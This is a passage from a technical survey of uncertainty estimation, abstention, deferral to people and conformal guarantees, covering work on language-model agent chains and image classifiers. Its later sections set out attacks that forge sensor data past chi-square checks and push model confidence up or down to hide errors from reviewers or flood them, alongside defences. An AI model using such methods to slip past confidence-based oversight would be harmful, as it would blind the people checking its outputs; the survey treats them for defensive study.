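A small calculation supports them. Suppose new evidence arrives that is ten times as likely if the ship carries weapons parts as it is for any other cargo:

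| Probabilities before the evidence | After it |
|---|---|
| Machine parts 0.60, weapons parts 0.35, grain 0.05 | Machine parts 0.14, weapons parts 0.84, grain 0.01 |
| Machine parts 0.60, weapons parts 0.05, grain 0.35 | Machine parts 0.41, weapons parts 0.34, grain 0.24 |

Both handoffs would contain "machine parts, 60%", but the evidence overturns that answer in only one of them. A receiver who has only the score can't tell which case it is.

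LProp therefore passes on a list of candidate answers. Each has a weight and a set of numbers taken from the first model's activations. When new evidence arrives, small trained networks update the weights:

new weight_i ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited weight_i + α × p_i] × exp(ρ_i)

p_i is the probability of answer i judged from the new evidence, α sets how much that evidence counts, and ρ_i is a further correction for each answer. The uncertainty is 1 minus the final weight of the chosen answer. Describing every alternative in text would also work in principle, but the descriptions would grow with each step and later models would have to process them all.

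Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other methods, using two models and four sets of questions. LProp had the best answers and the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, and used the fewest tokens. With Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LProp scored 0.831 for answer quality, compared with 0.787 for the next best method. Its AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.704 for the next best.

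The gain on BoolQ is surprising because each question has only two possible answers, so "yes, 60%" already implies "no, 40%". The improvement must come from something else, such as the activations or the training on labelled answers. LProp's tests, which remove one ingredient at a time, indicate that the activations help beyond the answer probabilities. A person can read the answers and weights but not the activations. The list of candidate answers is also fixed, so if the first model omitted the right answer, later evidence cannot add it, although a leftover category can absorb some of the weight.

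### Valid forms, inadequate evidence

Software that connects the stages of a chain often checks only whether each output has the right format. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested how this check responds to poor evidence, using 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. For each case, the model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited it and then handled escalation, the stage meant to deal with problems. Each case had four versions: one clean, one compressed with some loss of detail, one with parts missing and one with conflicting material added. The table shows the share of outputs in a valid format.

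| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation | Valid outputs that counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | All |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | None |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | None |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | None |

To a monitor that checked only the format, the chain would have appeared to work better on degraded evidence. The increases with missing parts could be due to chance, but the others were too large for that. Rahman does not settle on a cause, but notes that validity on clean evidence was low, which left plenty of room for improvement.

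An output counted as successful only if its format was valid and the model itself gave a positive verdict. The last column contains zeros because the model gave a negative verdict on every valid output from degraded evidence. All 141 valid audits of such evidence also flagged the problem, which is arguably what an overseer would want. However, none of the 112 valid escalation outputs recovered from the problem, and six of the audits offered false assurance despite having flagged it. The detection is also hard to judge because the shared files leave out the raw prompts, so outsiders can't easily check whether the wording revealed the degradation.

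### Which signals predict an agent's failure

Ma and colleagues compared how well a range of signals separated failed runs from successful ones on the same tasks. They ran six models on customer service conversations, command-line work and general research questions. SAUP weights the uncertainty of each step by the step's situation, and TRACER looks for critical episodes, using signs such as repetition. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three kinds of task.

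| Signal | Average of six models | GPT-oss-120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.636 | 0.492 | 0.806 |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.640 | 0.464 | 0.818 |
| UProp | 0.663 | 0.567 | 0.836 |
| SAUP | 0.666 | 0.520 | 0.842 |
| TRACER | 0.670 | 0.525 | 0.823 |
| RUPA | 0.706 | 0.577 | 0.861 |

RUPA's average of 0.706 means that, when a failed run is compared with a successful one, it gives the failed run higher uncertainty about seven times in ten. It had the best average for every model, though UProp beat it on customer service with two of them. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of signal. Every method did well on Gemma 4 31B, but none did much better than guessing on GPT-oss-120B. An engineer who validates a signal on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another.

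The figures also vary from one test to another. UProp averaged 0.628 on StrategyQA in its own paper but scored 0.462 in the LProp paper, which used a different model (Qwen3-8B) and set-up. Even within the RUPA paper, a preliminary test gives text probability AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301 on two kinds of customer service, which are hard to reconcile with the 0.547 in the main results for the same model and benchmark.

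In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded four models on long tasks (up to 50 steps) and found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number is probably informative because agents that get stuck tend to take longer.

An agent's confidence can be calibrated for each step but not for the whole task, because the chance that every step is right depends on whether the errors occur together, as it did for the stages that shared a scanned manifest. If an agent takes two steps and each is right 80% of the time, both could be right anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time.

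Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration at several checkpoints during a run and warn against pooling the results. In their experiments, pooling hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, much as an ECE computed over both clean and blurred images can hide overconfidence on the blurred ones.

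## Abstaining and deferring to a person

When its confidence is low, a system can decline to answer and leave the case to a person. This works only as well as the confidence estimate that triggers it, because the system will still answer if a bad input leaves its confidence high.

### Coverage and risk

A selective model combines a model that produces answers with a rule for releasing or withholding each one. The usual rule is to abstain if a score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

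The image classifier described earlier gives clean images a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 90% of them, but gives blurred images 0.85 and is right on only 60%. If half the images are blurred and the threshold is 0.80, the classifier answers on every image, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is 25%. With a threshold of 0.87, it abstains on the blurred images, which cuts coverage to 50% and risk to 10%. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

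Ortiz traced a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered in the test of video questions with fewer frames. With all the frames, the model answered 98.7% of questions with an error rate of 23.6% at a low threshold, and 63.7% with an error rate of 9.4% at a higher one. With only six frames, the higher threshold gave almost the same error rate, but the model answered 53.7% of questions. Ortiz takes this as a warning against tuning thresholds on full evidence. But answering fewer questions at the same error rate is roughly what an overseer would want when there is less evidence.

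### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out where to put the threshold in papers of 1957 and 1970. Say that a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Answering is cheaper than abstaining when 1 − p < c, so the system should answer only when

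p > 1 − c

If the loss from an error is M instead of 1, the condition becomes p > 1 − c/M. When boarding the wrong ship would be 1,000 times as bad as taking another look at the evidence, the commander needs the probability that it is the right ship to be above 99.9%.

The rule minimises the expected loss on each case, and therefore the total, only if p is the true probability. With c = 0.2, the classifier answers whenever its confidence is above 0.80. Suppose it reports 0.85 on blurred images but is right on only 60% of them. Answering then appears to have an expected loss of 0.15, but the actual figure is 0.4. If half the images are blurred and the average loss on the rest is 0.1, the overall average is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.20 from abstaining on every image.

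### Choosing a threshold that guarantees a risk level

An engineer who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can set the threshold by counting errors. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv developed a method for neural networks in 2017. On ImageNet, it allowed a network to answer 60% of cases with the right label missing from its top five guesses only 2% of the time. *SIFT* (2026), which applies the method to a detector of unfaithful reasoning in language models, states the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk is no higher than the target. The procedure is roughly as follows:

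- Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, and list some candidate thresholds.
- For each threshold, count the answered cases and the errors among them.
- Work out the highest error rate that is still plausible given those counts. With few cases, this is well above the observed rate.
- Use the threshold with the most coverage whose plausible maximum is below the target. If there is none, abstain on everything.

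Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the procedure must correct for that. A later method, Learn then Test, can do this by testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure.

For a target error rate of 10% and δ = 0.05, a threshold at which the system answers 200 of the labelled cases passes if at most 12 of those answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 29 answered cases to pass, or 299 if the target is 1%.

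Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends conformal prediction from intervals to other kinds of loss. The loss has to be bounded, and it must never rise as the setting gets stricter. For losses between 0 and 1 on n calibration cases, the method picks the least strict setting for which

(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the new case, whose unknown loss could be as high as 1. The expected loss on that case is then at most α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 9.

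When engineers use this for abstention, selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter, because a stricter threshold may remove right answers along with wrong ones. Engineers can instead count a loss of 1 whenever the model answers and is wrong. That limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, which is a weaker guarantee. If the limit is 10% and the model answers 40% of cases, up to a quarter of its answers may be wrong.

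### Why the guarantee lapses under shift

Both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If they don't, a guarantee can fail even when the score still separates right from wrong answers equally well. For example, a threshold might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 10% of the model's answers are wrong, the error rate among accepted answers is 0.02/0.83 = 2.4%. If fog raises the share of wrong answers to 40%, the same threshold gives an error rate of 0.08/0.62 = 13%.

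In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) used ensembles of four networks to detect cars in lidar data and rejected any detection with high uncertainty. They chose a threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below 10%. That share was about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. An engineer who monitored only how well the uncertainty score ranked wrong detections above correct ones would have missed this increase, because the score's AUROC was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain. The main change was that wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections, including rejected ones. They were also spread differently over the frames.

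The ranking was also worse for distant cars. On the KITTI driving data, one score's AUROC fell from 0.92 for near detections to 0.85 for far ones, while the share of wrong detections rose from 34% to 76%.

With a limit of 1%, some thresholds held after conditions changed, but they let through at most 29% of the correct detections. Nobody reviews the rejected detections, and the planner doesn't receive those cars, so abstaining can also be dangerous in this chain.

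These figures treat every frame as independent, although frames half a second apart show mostly the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 tests could show whether the limit held. Certifying a 1% limit would take at least 299 independent recordings from each condition, with no wrong acceptances in any of them, but the nuScenes validation data contain only 24 daytime recordings in rain.

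Language models have the same problem when the mix of questions changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds for abstaining using science questions with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones, then made half the test questions hard. The error rate should have exceeded the 10% limit in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Some of these breaches are probably due to chance, since 9% to 11% of trials exceeded the limit even with an unchanged mix. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty eliminated the breaches for Qwen and Llama and reduced them to 11% of trials for Gemma.

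Engineers could likewise set separate thresholds for clear and foggy images, if the system can tell them apart. But protecting every group means answering fewer questions. With the mix of difficulty levels unchanged, Qwen answered 48% of questions under a method that certified each level separately, compared with 85% under a single threshold.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. In *SHIFT-JEV*, each model abstains when its highest option probability falls below a threshold certified to keep the error rate at or below 10%. They then changed the data in nine ways and tested each change with three training runs, giving 27 tests per model. The error rate exceeded 10% in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. With a learned score that also used the number of options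 and the gap between the top two probabilities, it exceeded 10% in 5 and 3 tests respectively. On the two hardest sets of questions, no threshold could have helped much, because 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in.

### How far selective classifiers are from the best possible curve

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy a but accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. At coverage κ, the ideal classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers is

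1 if κ ≤ a, and a/κ if κ > a

The classifier in the running example has an overall accuracy of 75% when half the images are blurred. At 50% coverage, its accuracy is 90%, which is 10 percentage points below the ideal of 100%. At 90% coverage, even the ideal is only 83%.

They trace the gap to five sources:

- **Noise in the data.** This is aleatoric uncertainty, which no score can remove.
- **A model that is too weak.** It gets cases wrong that a better model would get right from the same input.
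- **Bad ranking.** The score puts some wrong answers above right ones.
- **Too little data.** With few labelled cases, the threshold and the measured accuracy are both imprecise.
- **Imperfect training and dataset shift.**

The sum of these terms is an upper limit on the gap. The terms also interact, since a stronger network usually ranks its answers better too.

In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, because the curve depends only on the order of the cases, which temperature scaling seldom alters. It can change the order only when there are three or more classes. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two images have confidences of 0.58 and 0.51, which become 0.41 and 0.43 at a temperature of 3. In the same CIFAR-100 tests, ensembles of five networks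 reduced the gap most.

They argue that such swaps are very rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak because the order stays reversed after the curves cross. The measured results are better evidence that the effect is small.

Calibration is still useful for abstention. In the Chow example, calibrating the score for blurred images makes the classifier abstain on them, which lowers the average loss from 0.25 to 0.15. With a fixed threshold, calibration determines the system's position on a curve whose quality depends on ranking.

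*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a method that compares one network's predictions at different points in its training, which takes less computation than an ensemble. But better ranking on familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar data. In the joint paper, the gap widened as the researchers corrupted images more heavily, and the gap was also a problem on tissue slides from a different hospital.

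### Likelihood-ratio selectors

What would the best score look like? Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, answer with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933. Among all rules that reject a given share of right answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers ranks cases by

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Here p_c(x) is how common an input like x is among the cases the model gets right, and p_w(x) is how common it is among those it gets wrong. This fits with Chow's rule, because

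odds of being right = (a / (1 − a)) × s(x)

where a is again the overall accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the first factor falls from 9 to 1.5. A case with the same likelihood ratio is then much less likely to be right, and the threshold has to rise even if the order stays perfect.

The two distributions are unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate them from distances between a network's internal features. One of their scores, Δ-KNN, compares an input's distance to the nearest training examples the model got right with its distance to the nearest ones it got wrong. They also combine this score with the margin between the two highest logits. The table shows the average risk over all coverage levels, in percent. The image results are for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, and the review results are for a small language model.

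| Score | Normal photographs | With sketches | With corrupted photographs | With shifted product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 9.1 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Distance to any training examples | 10.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |
| Logit margin | 4.8 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| Δ-KNN with logit margin | 4.0 | 6.1 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Comparing the two distances works much better than measuring distance alone, which is a reason to be cautious about treating every unusual input as a likely error. However, the logit margin, an existing method, accounts for much of the improvement over softmax probability on images. On product reviews the gains are tiny, and the best combination, which used a different distance measure, reached 13.6.

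The shifted test sets also included normal data, so these scores partly separate easy normal cases from hard shifted ones. A system in thick fog would have only the hard cases. The examples of wrong answers also come from the training data, so an image with a new kind of damage may be far from both groups.

### When dropping the least confident cases stops helping

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nearly all the inputs are bad. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a set of features. Eight of the encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

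Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Dropping the least confident 10% of cases raised accuracy on clear images, but this gain shrank to about zero as the corruption increased. For a few encoders, dropping those cases slightly lowered accuracy, because the dropped answers were more accurate than the ones that remained.

Arithmetic explains some of that decline. If 84% of answers are right, a perfect selector that drops 10% of cases raises accuracy to 93%. If only 15% are right, the same selector raises accuracy to only 17%, because most of the wrong answers remain. A fixed 10% abstention rate is a poor test when a sensible system would abstain on nearly everything.

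A second measure gives better evidence that the ranking itself got worse. It is the area between a model's risk-coverage curve and the best possible curve, which was 0.038 on clear images, 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. A random order would give about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the same average accuracies. The area therefore rose from about a quarter of the random-order value on clear images to about 70% of it at the fifth level. These shares are approximate because they are calculated from averages over encoders and datasets.

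A fixed confidence threshold would probably not have worked either. Under the heaviest cloud, two of the encoders had calibration errors of about 0.7, mostly from overconfidence, so their average confidence was probably above 0.7 on images they usually got wrong. Temperature scaling based on clear images did not help. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

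The corruptions were synthetic, and Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders themselves, which could change the results.

### A separate check on the input

If a model's confidence is unreliable on bad inputs, a separate detector can trigger abstention instead. The detector might measure blur, count missing fields, check the age of the data, or look for unusual patterns in the network's features. When it finds a problem, the system abstains, however confident the model is.

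The detector doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it catches 90% of blurred images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. With the classifier from the Chow example and c = 0.2, the average costs are:

| System | Half the images blurred | One in ten blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Threshold and detector | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Threshold and a perfect detector | 0.15 | 0.11 |
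| Abstain on everything | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each blurred image the detector catches reduces the loss by 0.2, and each false alarm adds 0.1. The detector is worth having if more than about 3% of images are blurred.

The example assumes a detector for a defect known to cause errors. Many detectors look for unfamiliar inputs instead, and these are less dependable. In tests by Saeed and colleagues, the distance between a new input and familiar ones ranked errors little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and some familiar-looking ones were hard. Another of their detectors, which tracks how often the model picks each label, detected 95% to 99% of changes in label frequency. But those changes did not lower accuracy, so abstaining in response to the alarms would have had no benefit.

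They also used the distance to send unfamiliar inputs to a stricter threshold, which hardly changed the number of failures. This is weak evidence against separate detectors, because the "stricter" threshold was often the same as the normal one. Applying the stricter of the two thresholds to every input gave the fewest failures, 3 and 2 out of 27, but cut the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

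Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the network's internal features, which change when the image degrades. In their data, however, the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images were the most overconfident on corrupted images and had the features that changed least. A detector built on those features might therefore miss degradation in the encoders that most need it. Measuring the image directly avoids this problem, at least for defects that engineers have anticipated and nobody has disguised.

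Ortiz proposes a softer version, which caps confidence at the highest accuracy the available evidence could support. For the blurred images, a cap of 0.60 would make the system abstain at c = 0.2. But estimating the cap for a new kind of damage would be about as hard as calibrating the model for it.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives abstaining a fixed cost, but when a person takes over, the cost depends on how likely that person is to be right. If h is that probability and t is the cost of the person's time, deferring costs 1 − h + t. The system should therefore answer only when

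p > h − t

If a person is right 85% of the time and their time counts as a loss of 0.05, deferring to them has an expected loss of 0.20, the value used for c so far.

David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel called this problem learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a classifier one extra output, "defer", and trained it with the loss

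L = −log q_y − m × log q_defer

Here q_y is the output for the true class, q_defer is the output for deferring, and m is 1 if the person got that training case right and 0 if not. With enough data, "defer" becomes the largest output when the person is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer. If the classifier gives two kinds of ship probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the person is right 85% of the time, the three outputs are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46, so the case goes to the person. A radiologist might be better than a model at rare diseases and worse at tiny fractures, and this method can learn to divide the work accordingly.

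A system that learns when to defer needs the person's answers on the training cases, which can be expensive to collect. Its estimate of the person's accuracy also comes from those cases, and is as vulnerable to distribution shift as any other estimate. For example, if the person labelled only clear photographs, the system has learned nothing about how well they read blurred ones.

A person who receives the same blurred photograph has lost the same detail. Suppose the person's accuracy on blurred photographs is 65%, not 85%. The options for one such photograph, on which the model is right 60% of the time, are:

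| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The model answers | 0.40 |
| A person answers from the same photograph | 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 |
| A person answers with help from another source and is right 85% of the time | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 |
| The system gets a clear photograph for 0.10, and the model answers | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

Deferring to a person gains nothing here if the person has no new evidence. It could even do harm, because others may treat the person's answer as an independent check. The person needs something the model did not have, such as a radio call to the ship, the original document instead of the scan, or time to wait for the fog to lift. A handoff that gives the reason for abstaining, such as "image blurred", would help the person choose among these.

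The number of cases a person can review also limits deferral. If each review takes five minutes, one person can handle 96 cases in an eight-hour day. Suppose a system receives 1,000 photographs a day and defers every blurred one. If one in ten is blurred, the person gets about 100, which is just about manageable. If fog blurs half of them, the person gets 500 and has less than a minute for each. The person's accuracy will probably fall, and h with it, so a rule based on unhurried reviews will defer too many cases.

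If reviewers can take only 96 cases, the system should send the ones where h − p is largest, since those gain most from a person's attention. This is equivalent to raising t, the gain required to justify a person's time, until only 96 cases qualify. The other 404 still need a decision, but letting the model answer them brings back the errors abstention was meant to prevent, and leaving them in a queue lets the data go out of date.

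Abstentions tend to cluster, because a bank of fog or a failing sensor affects many cases at once. The average abstention rate is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers to employ.

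## When inputs are manipulated on purpose

Fog blurs photographs whether or not the system checks for blur, but an attacker can find out what the system checks and send inputs that pass. A detector that catches 95% of accidental faults might catch no forgeries, because the attacker only has to find inputs that resemble the 5% it misses. The same problem affects a classifier's accuracy rate. If the classifier is wrong on one input in 10,000, an attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it repeatedly, and the classifier will be wrong every time.

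### False data that a filter's test cannot detect

In a false data injection attack, someone alters the readings that reach a fusion system. The attacker may break the messages' encryption or interfere with the sensor itself, for example by putting a heater near a thermometer (Chattopadhyay and Mitra, 2018, *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*).

The usual defence is a chi-square test, which adds up the normalised innovation squared (NIS) over a window of recent readings and raises an alarm if the total is too high. If the false data produce innovations with the same statistics as genuine ones, the alarm goes off as often as it would with genuine data, whatever the threshold or window length.

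The radar example shows how much damage this can hide. The prediction has a variance of 4, R is 1 and the gain is 0.8. NIS squares the innovation, so −3 gives the same value as 3. If false readings reverse the sign of the innovation, its average NIS is still 1, but the filter moves its estimate the wrong way. The actual error variance after one reading is

(1 + 0.8)² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 13.6

while the filter reports 0.8. Ignoring the radar would have left a variance of only 4.

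A sensor that the attacker cannot reach makes the attack detectable again. Suppose a second radar, also with R = 1, is known to be safe. The difference between two unaltered readings has a variance of 2, but the difference between the false reading and the safe one has a variance of 18. The comparison works because it does not use the filter's prediction.

Often nobody knows which sensors are safe. Chattopadhyay and Mitra assume only that the attacker controls no more than a certain number at once. Their detector estimates the state from different groups of sensors and checks whether the estimates disagree. In simulations, its detection probability at a low false alarm rate was up to 75% higher than an earlier method's, even though that method had a list of safe sensors. A related algorithm reduces the influence of false readings without identifying their source, and cut the mean squared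 error by up to half.

These are best-case figures, and the method works only if each sensor can track the state on its own. Cross-checks also fail if the attacker controls every group. For example, one heater could warm three thermometers in the same room, and their readings would agree. RAIM has a similar weakness, because an attacker can make several false measurements consistent with each other. A radar and a satellite photograph are harder to falsify together than two radars on one network.

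### Forced overconfidence and forced underconfidence

Changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can alter a neural network's answer, or alter only its confidence in that answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes what an attacker could gain from this. The attacker can raise the model's confidence on doubtful inputs, so that errors a person should have inspected go unnoticed, or lower it on good inputs, so that reviewers are flooded with cases. For example, a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is unsure could be overloaded with unnecessary ones.

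Flooding also makes each warning less informative. Suppose the image classifier from the earlier examples receives 1,000 photographs a day and sends the 100 blurred ones to a person, who finds that 40 are misclassified. An attacker then lowers the classifier's confidence on 400 clean photographs, 40 of which are misclassified. The person now gets 500 photographs with 80 errors, so the share of warnings that point to an error falls from 40% to 16%. Reviewers have less time for each warning and more reason to ignore it.

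Monitoring the model's accuracy would not reveal either attack, because the answers stay the same.

### Damage to calibration

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) measured how far an attacker can move a model's confidence without changing any predicted label. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which correctly labeled 88% of the CIFAR-100 test images. The mixed attack raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones.

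| Attack | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Forced overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Forced underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Mixed | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 |

ECE is a poor measure of the harm from forced overconfidence and makes it look mild here. With 88% accuracy, even 100% confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only 0.12. The average confidence was 0.996, so the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.96, and hardly any practical threshold would have sent many of them to a person.

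In theory, the mixed attack can reach an ECE of 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. Wrong answers at full confidence contribute 1 − q, and right answers at the lowest possible confidence contribute q (1 − 1/K). For this classifier the limit is 0.991, but the measured ECE was 0.606 because the researchers limited how long each attack ran. On German traffic signs, where the classifier was 97% accurate, the mixed attack raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.419. In a separate comparison of small changes, lowering confidence consistently took less effort than raising it.

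In one test, an ensemble looked safer under attack than it was. Obadinma and colleagues prepared an underconfidence attack against one network and tested it on an ensemble of that network and ResNet-50. The ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.028 to 0.091, but its average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.71. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have dropped to 80% or less. The attack had left the single network's answers unchanged, but it changed some of the ensemble's.

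### Damage to ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, manipulated inputs to disrupt the order of networks' confidence scores. For five networks on ImageNet, attacks that used no knowledge of the networks' internals increased the area under the risk-coverage curve (smaller is better) to between 3.5 and 6.5 times its original size without changing accuracy.

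The attack raised ResNet-50's area from 0.070 to 0.457 without using the network's internals. A random order would give about 0.24, so a user would have done better to keep the answers with the lowest confidence. When the attack used the internals, EfficientNet's area reached 0.553, close to the maximum of 0.558, which would mean every wrong answer ranked ahead of every right one. Almost all of EfficientNet's 20% most confident answers were wrong.

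SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output for rejecting inputs, did no better. In one test, it answered 78% of cases, and 0.7% of those answers were wrong. Under attack, 8.3% of its answers were wrong, which is the rate one would get if the network answered every case it got wrong.

To reorder the scores like this, the attacker has to know or guess which answers are wrong, which limits large-scale attacks. But some attackers want a particular answer whether or not it is correct. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans could raise the confidence of every "approve".

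### How well the defences held up

Adversarial training adds manipulated examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Obadinma and colleagues used the mixed attack on CIFAR-100 to compare adversarial training with methods that recalibrate the scores after training. The last row shows a network of a different design, taken from a public ranking of robust models.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
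|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Published robust network | 62% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on normal images but did not help under attack. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The attack hardly changed the published network's expected calibration error (ECE), but that network was already badly calibrated.

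Compression scaling, which the researchers designed for these attacks, has the best figures among the ResNet-50 defences, but an overseer should be wary of it. It moves low confidence scores into a narrow, higher range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. This corrects the average score when an attacker has lowered the scores, but it would also raise scores that are low for a good reason, such as fog. It also keeps the scores in the same order, so wrong answers that the attack ranked highest stay highest.

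The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated ordinary manipulated images from clean ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00) but scored only 0.52 on forced overconfidence, which is close to guessing. Results varied, though, and the same detector scored 0.99 on traffic signs against another version of the attack.

Ledda and colleagues are more positive about adversarial training. They tested 23 published networks trained this way and found that 21 were underconfident on average even on clean images. For two classes, they derive the reason. If the true probability of an answer is z and the attacker can shift the output by β, the best output for the network to learn is

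z − β (2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is 0.82. The derivation assumes an idealised equilibrium, but it fits the measurements. Since the networks start underconfident, an attacker has to raise their confidence a long way before they become overconfident. After an attack meant to raise their confidence, only 9 of the 23 networks were overconfident on average.

That average can mislead because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. In one network, the attack reduced the average gap from 14 percentage points to zero, which looks like an improvement. Some networks also remained vulnerable in other ways. One separated familiar images from images of new classes with an AUROC of 0.84, but the AUROC fell to 0.35 when an attacker disguised the new images. Another network was hardly affected by any attack, but Ledda and colleagues consider its result unreliable because the attack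 method may not work properly on its design.

Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, found that adversarial training gave no significant protection. The two results may be compatible. Adversarial training makes it harder to push an input across the boundary between two answers, which limits how far confidence can fall, but reversing the order of two similar scores takes a much smaller change. Adversarial training may therefore protect calibration better than ranking, though Galil and El-Yaniv tested only one such network, so this explanation needs more evidence.

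### Robust conformal prediction

Tests like these cover only attacks that somebody has tried, whereas a mathematical guarantee can cover every attack of a certain kind. Ordinary conformal prediction offers no such guarantee, because manipulated inputs violate its assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with demonstrating this failure in 2022 and proposing a robust version. By 2025, other researchers had extended the guarantees to attackers who also tamper with the training data.

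For classification, conformal prediction reports a set of labels. Each label y gets a score s(x, y) that measures how badly it fits the input x, and the set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold q. The robust version assumes that the attacker can change the input by no more than a distance ε, and it includes every label whose score could have been q or lower before the change.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, do this with networks whose output cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. If L is the corresponding multiple for the score, the rule becomes

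s(x, y) − L ε ≤ q

Suppose q is 0.50 and L ε is 0.10. A photograph gives scores of 0.20 for "cargo ship", 0.55 for "tanker" and 0.90 for "fishing boat". The ordinary set contains only "cargo ship". The robust set also contains "tanker", because an attacker could have raised its score from as low as 0.45. If the target is 90%, the robust set contains the true label at least that often, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

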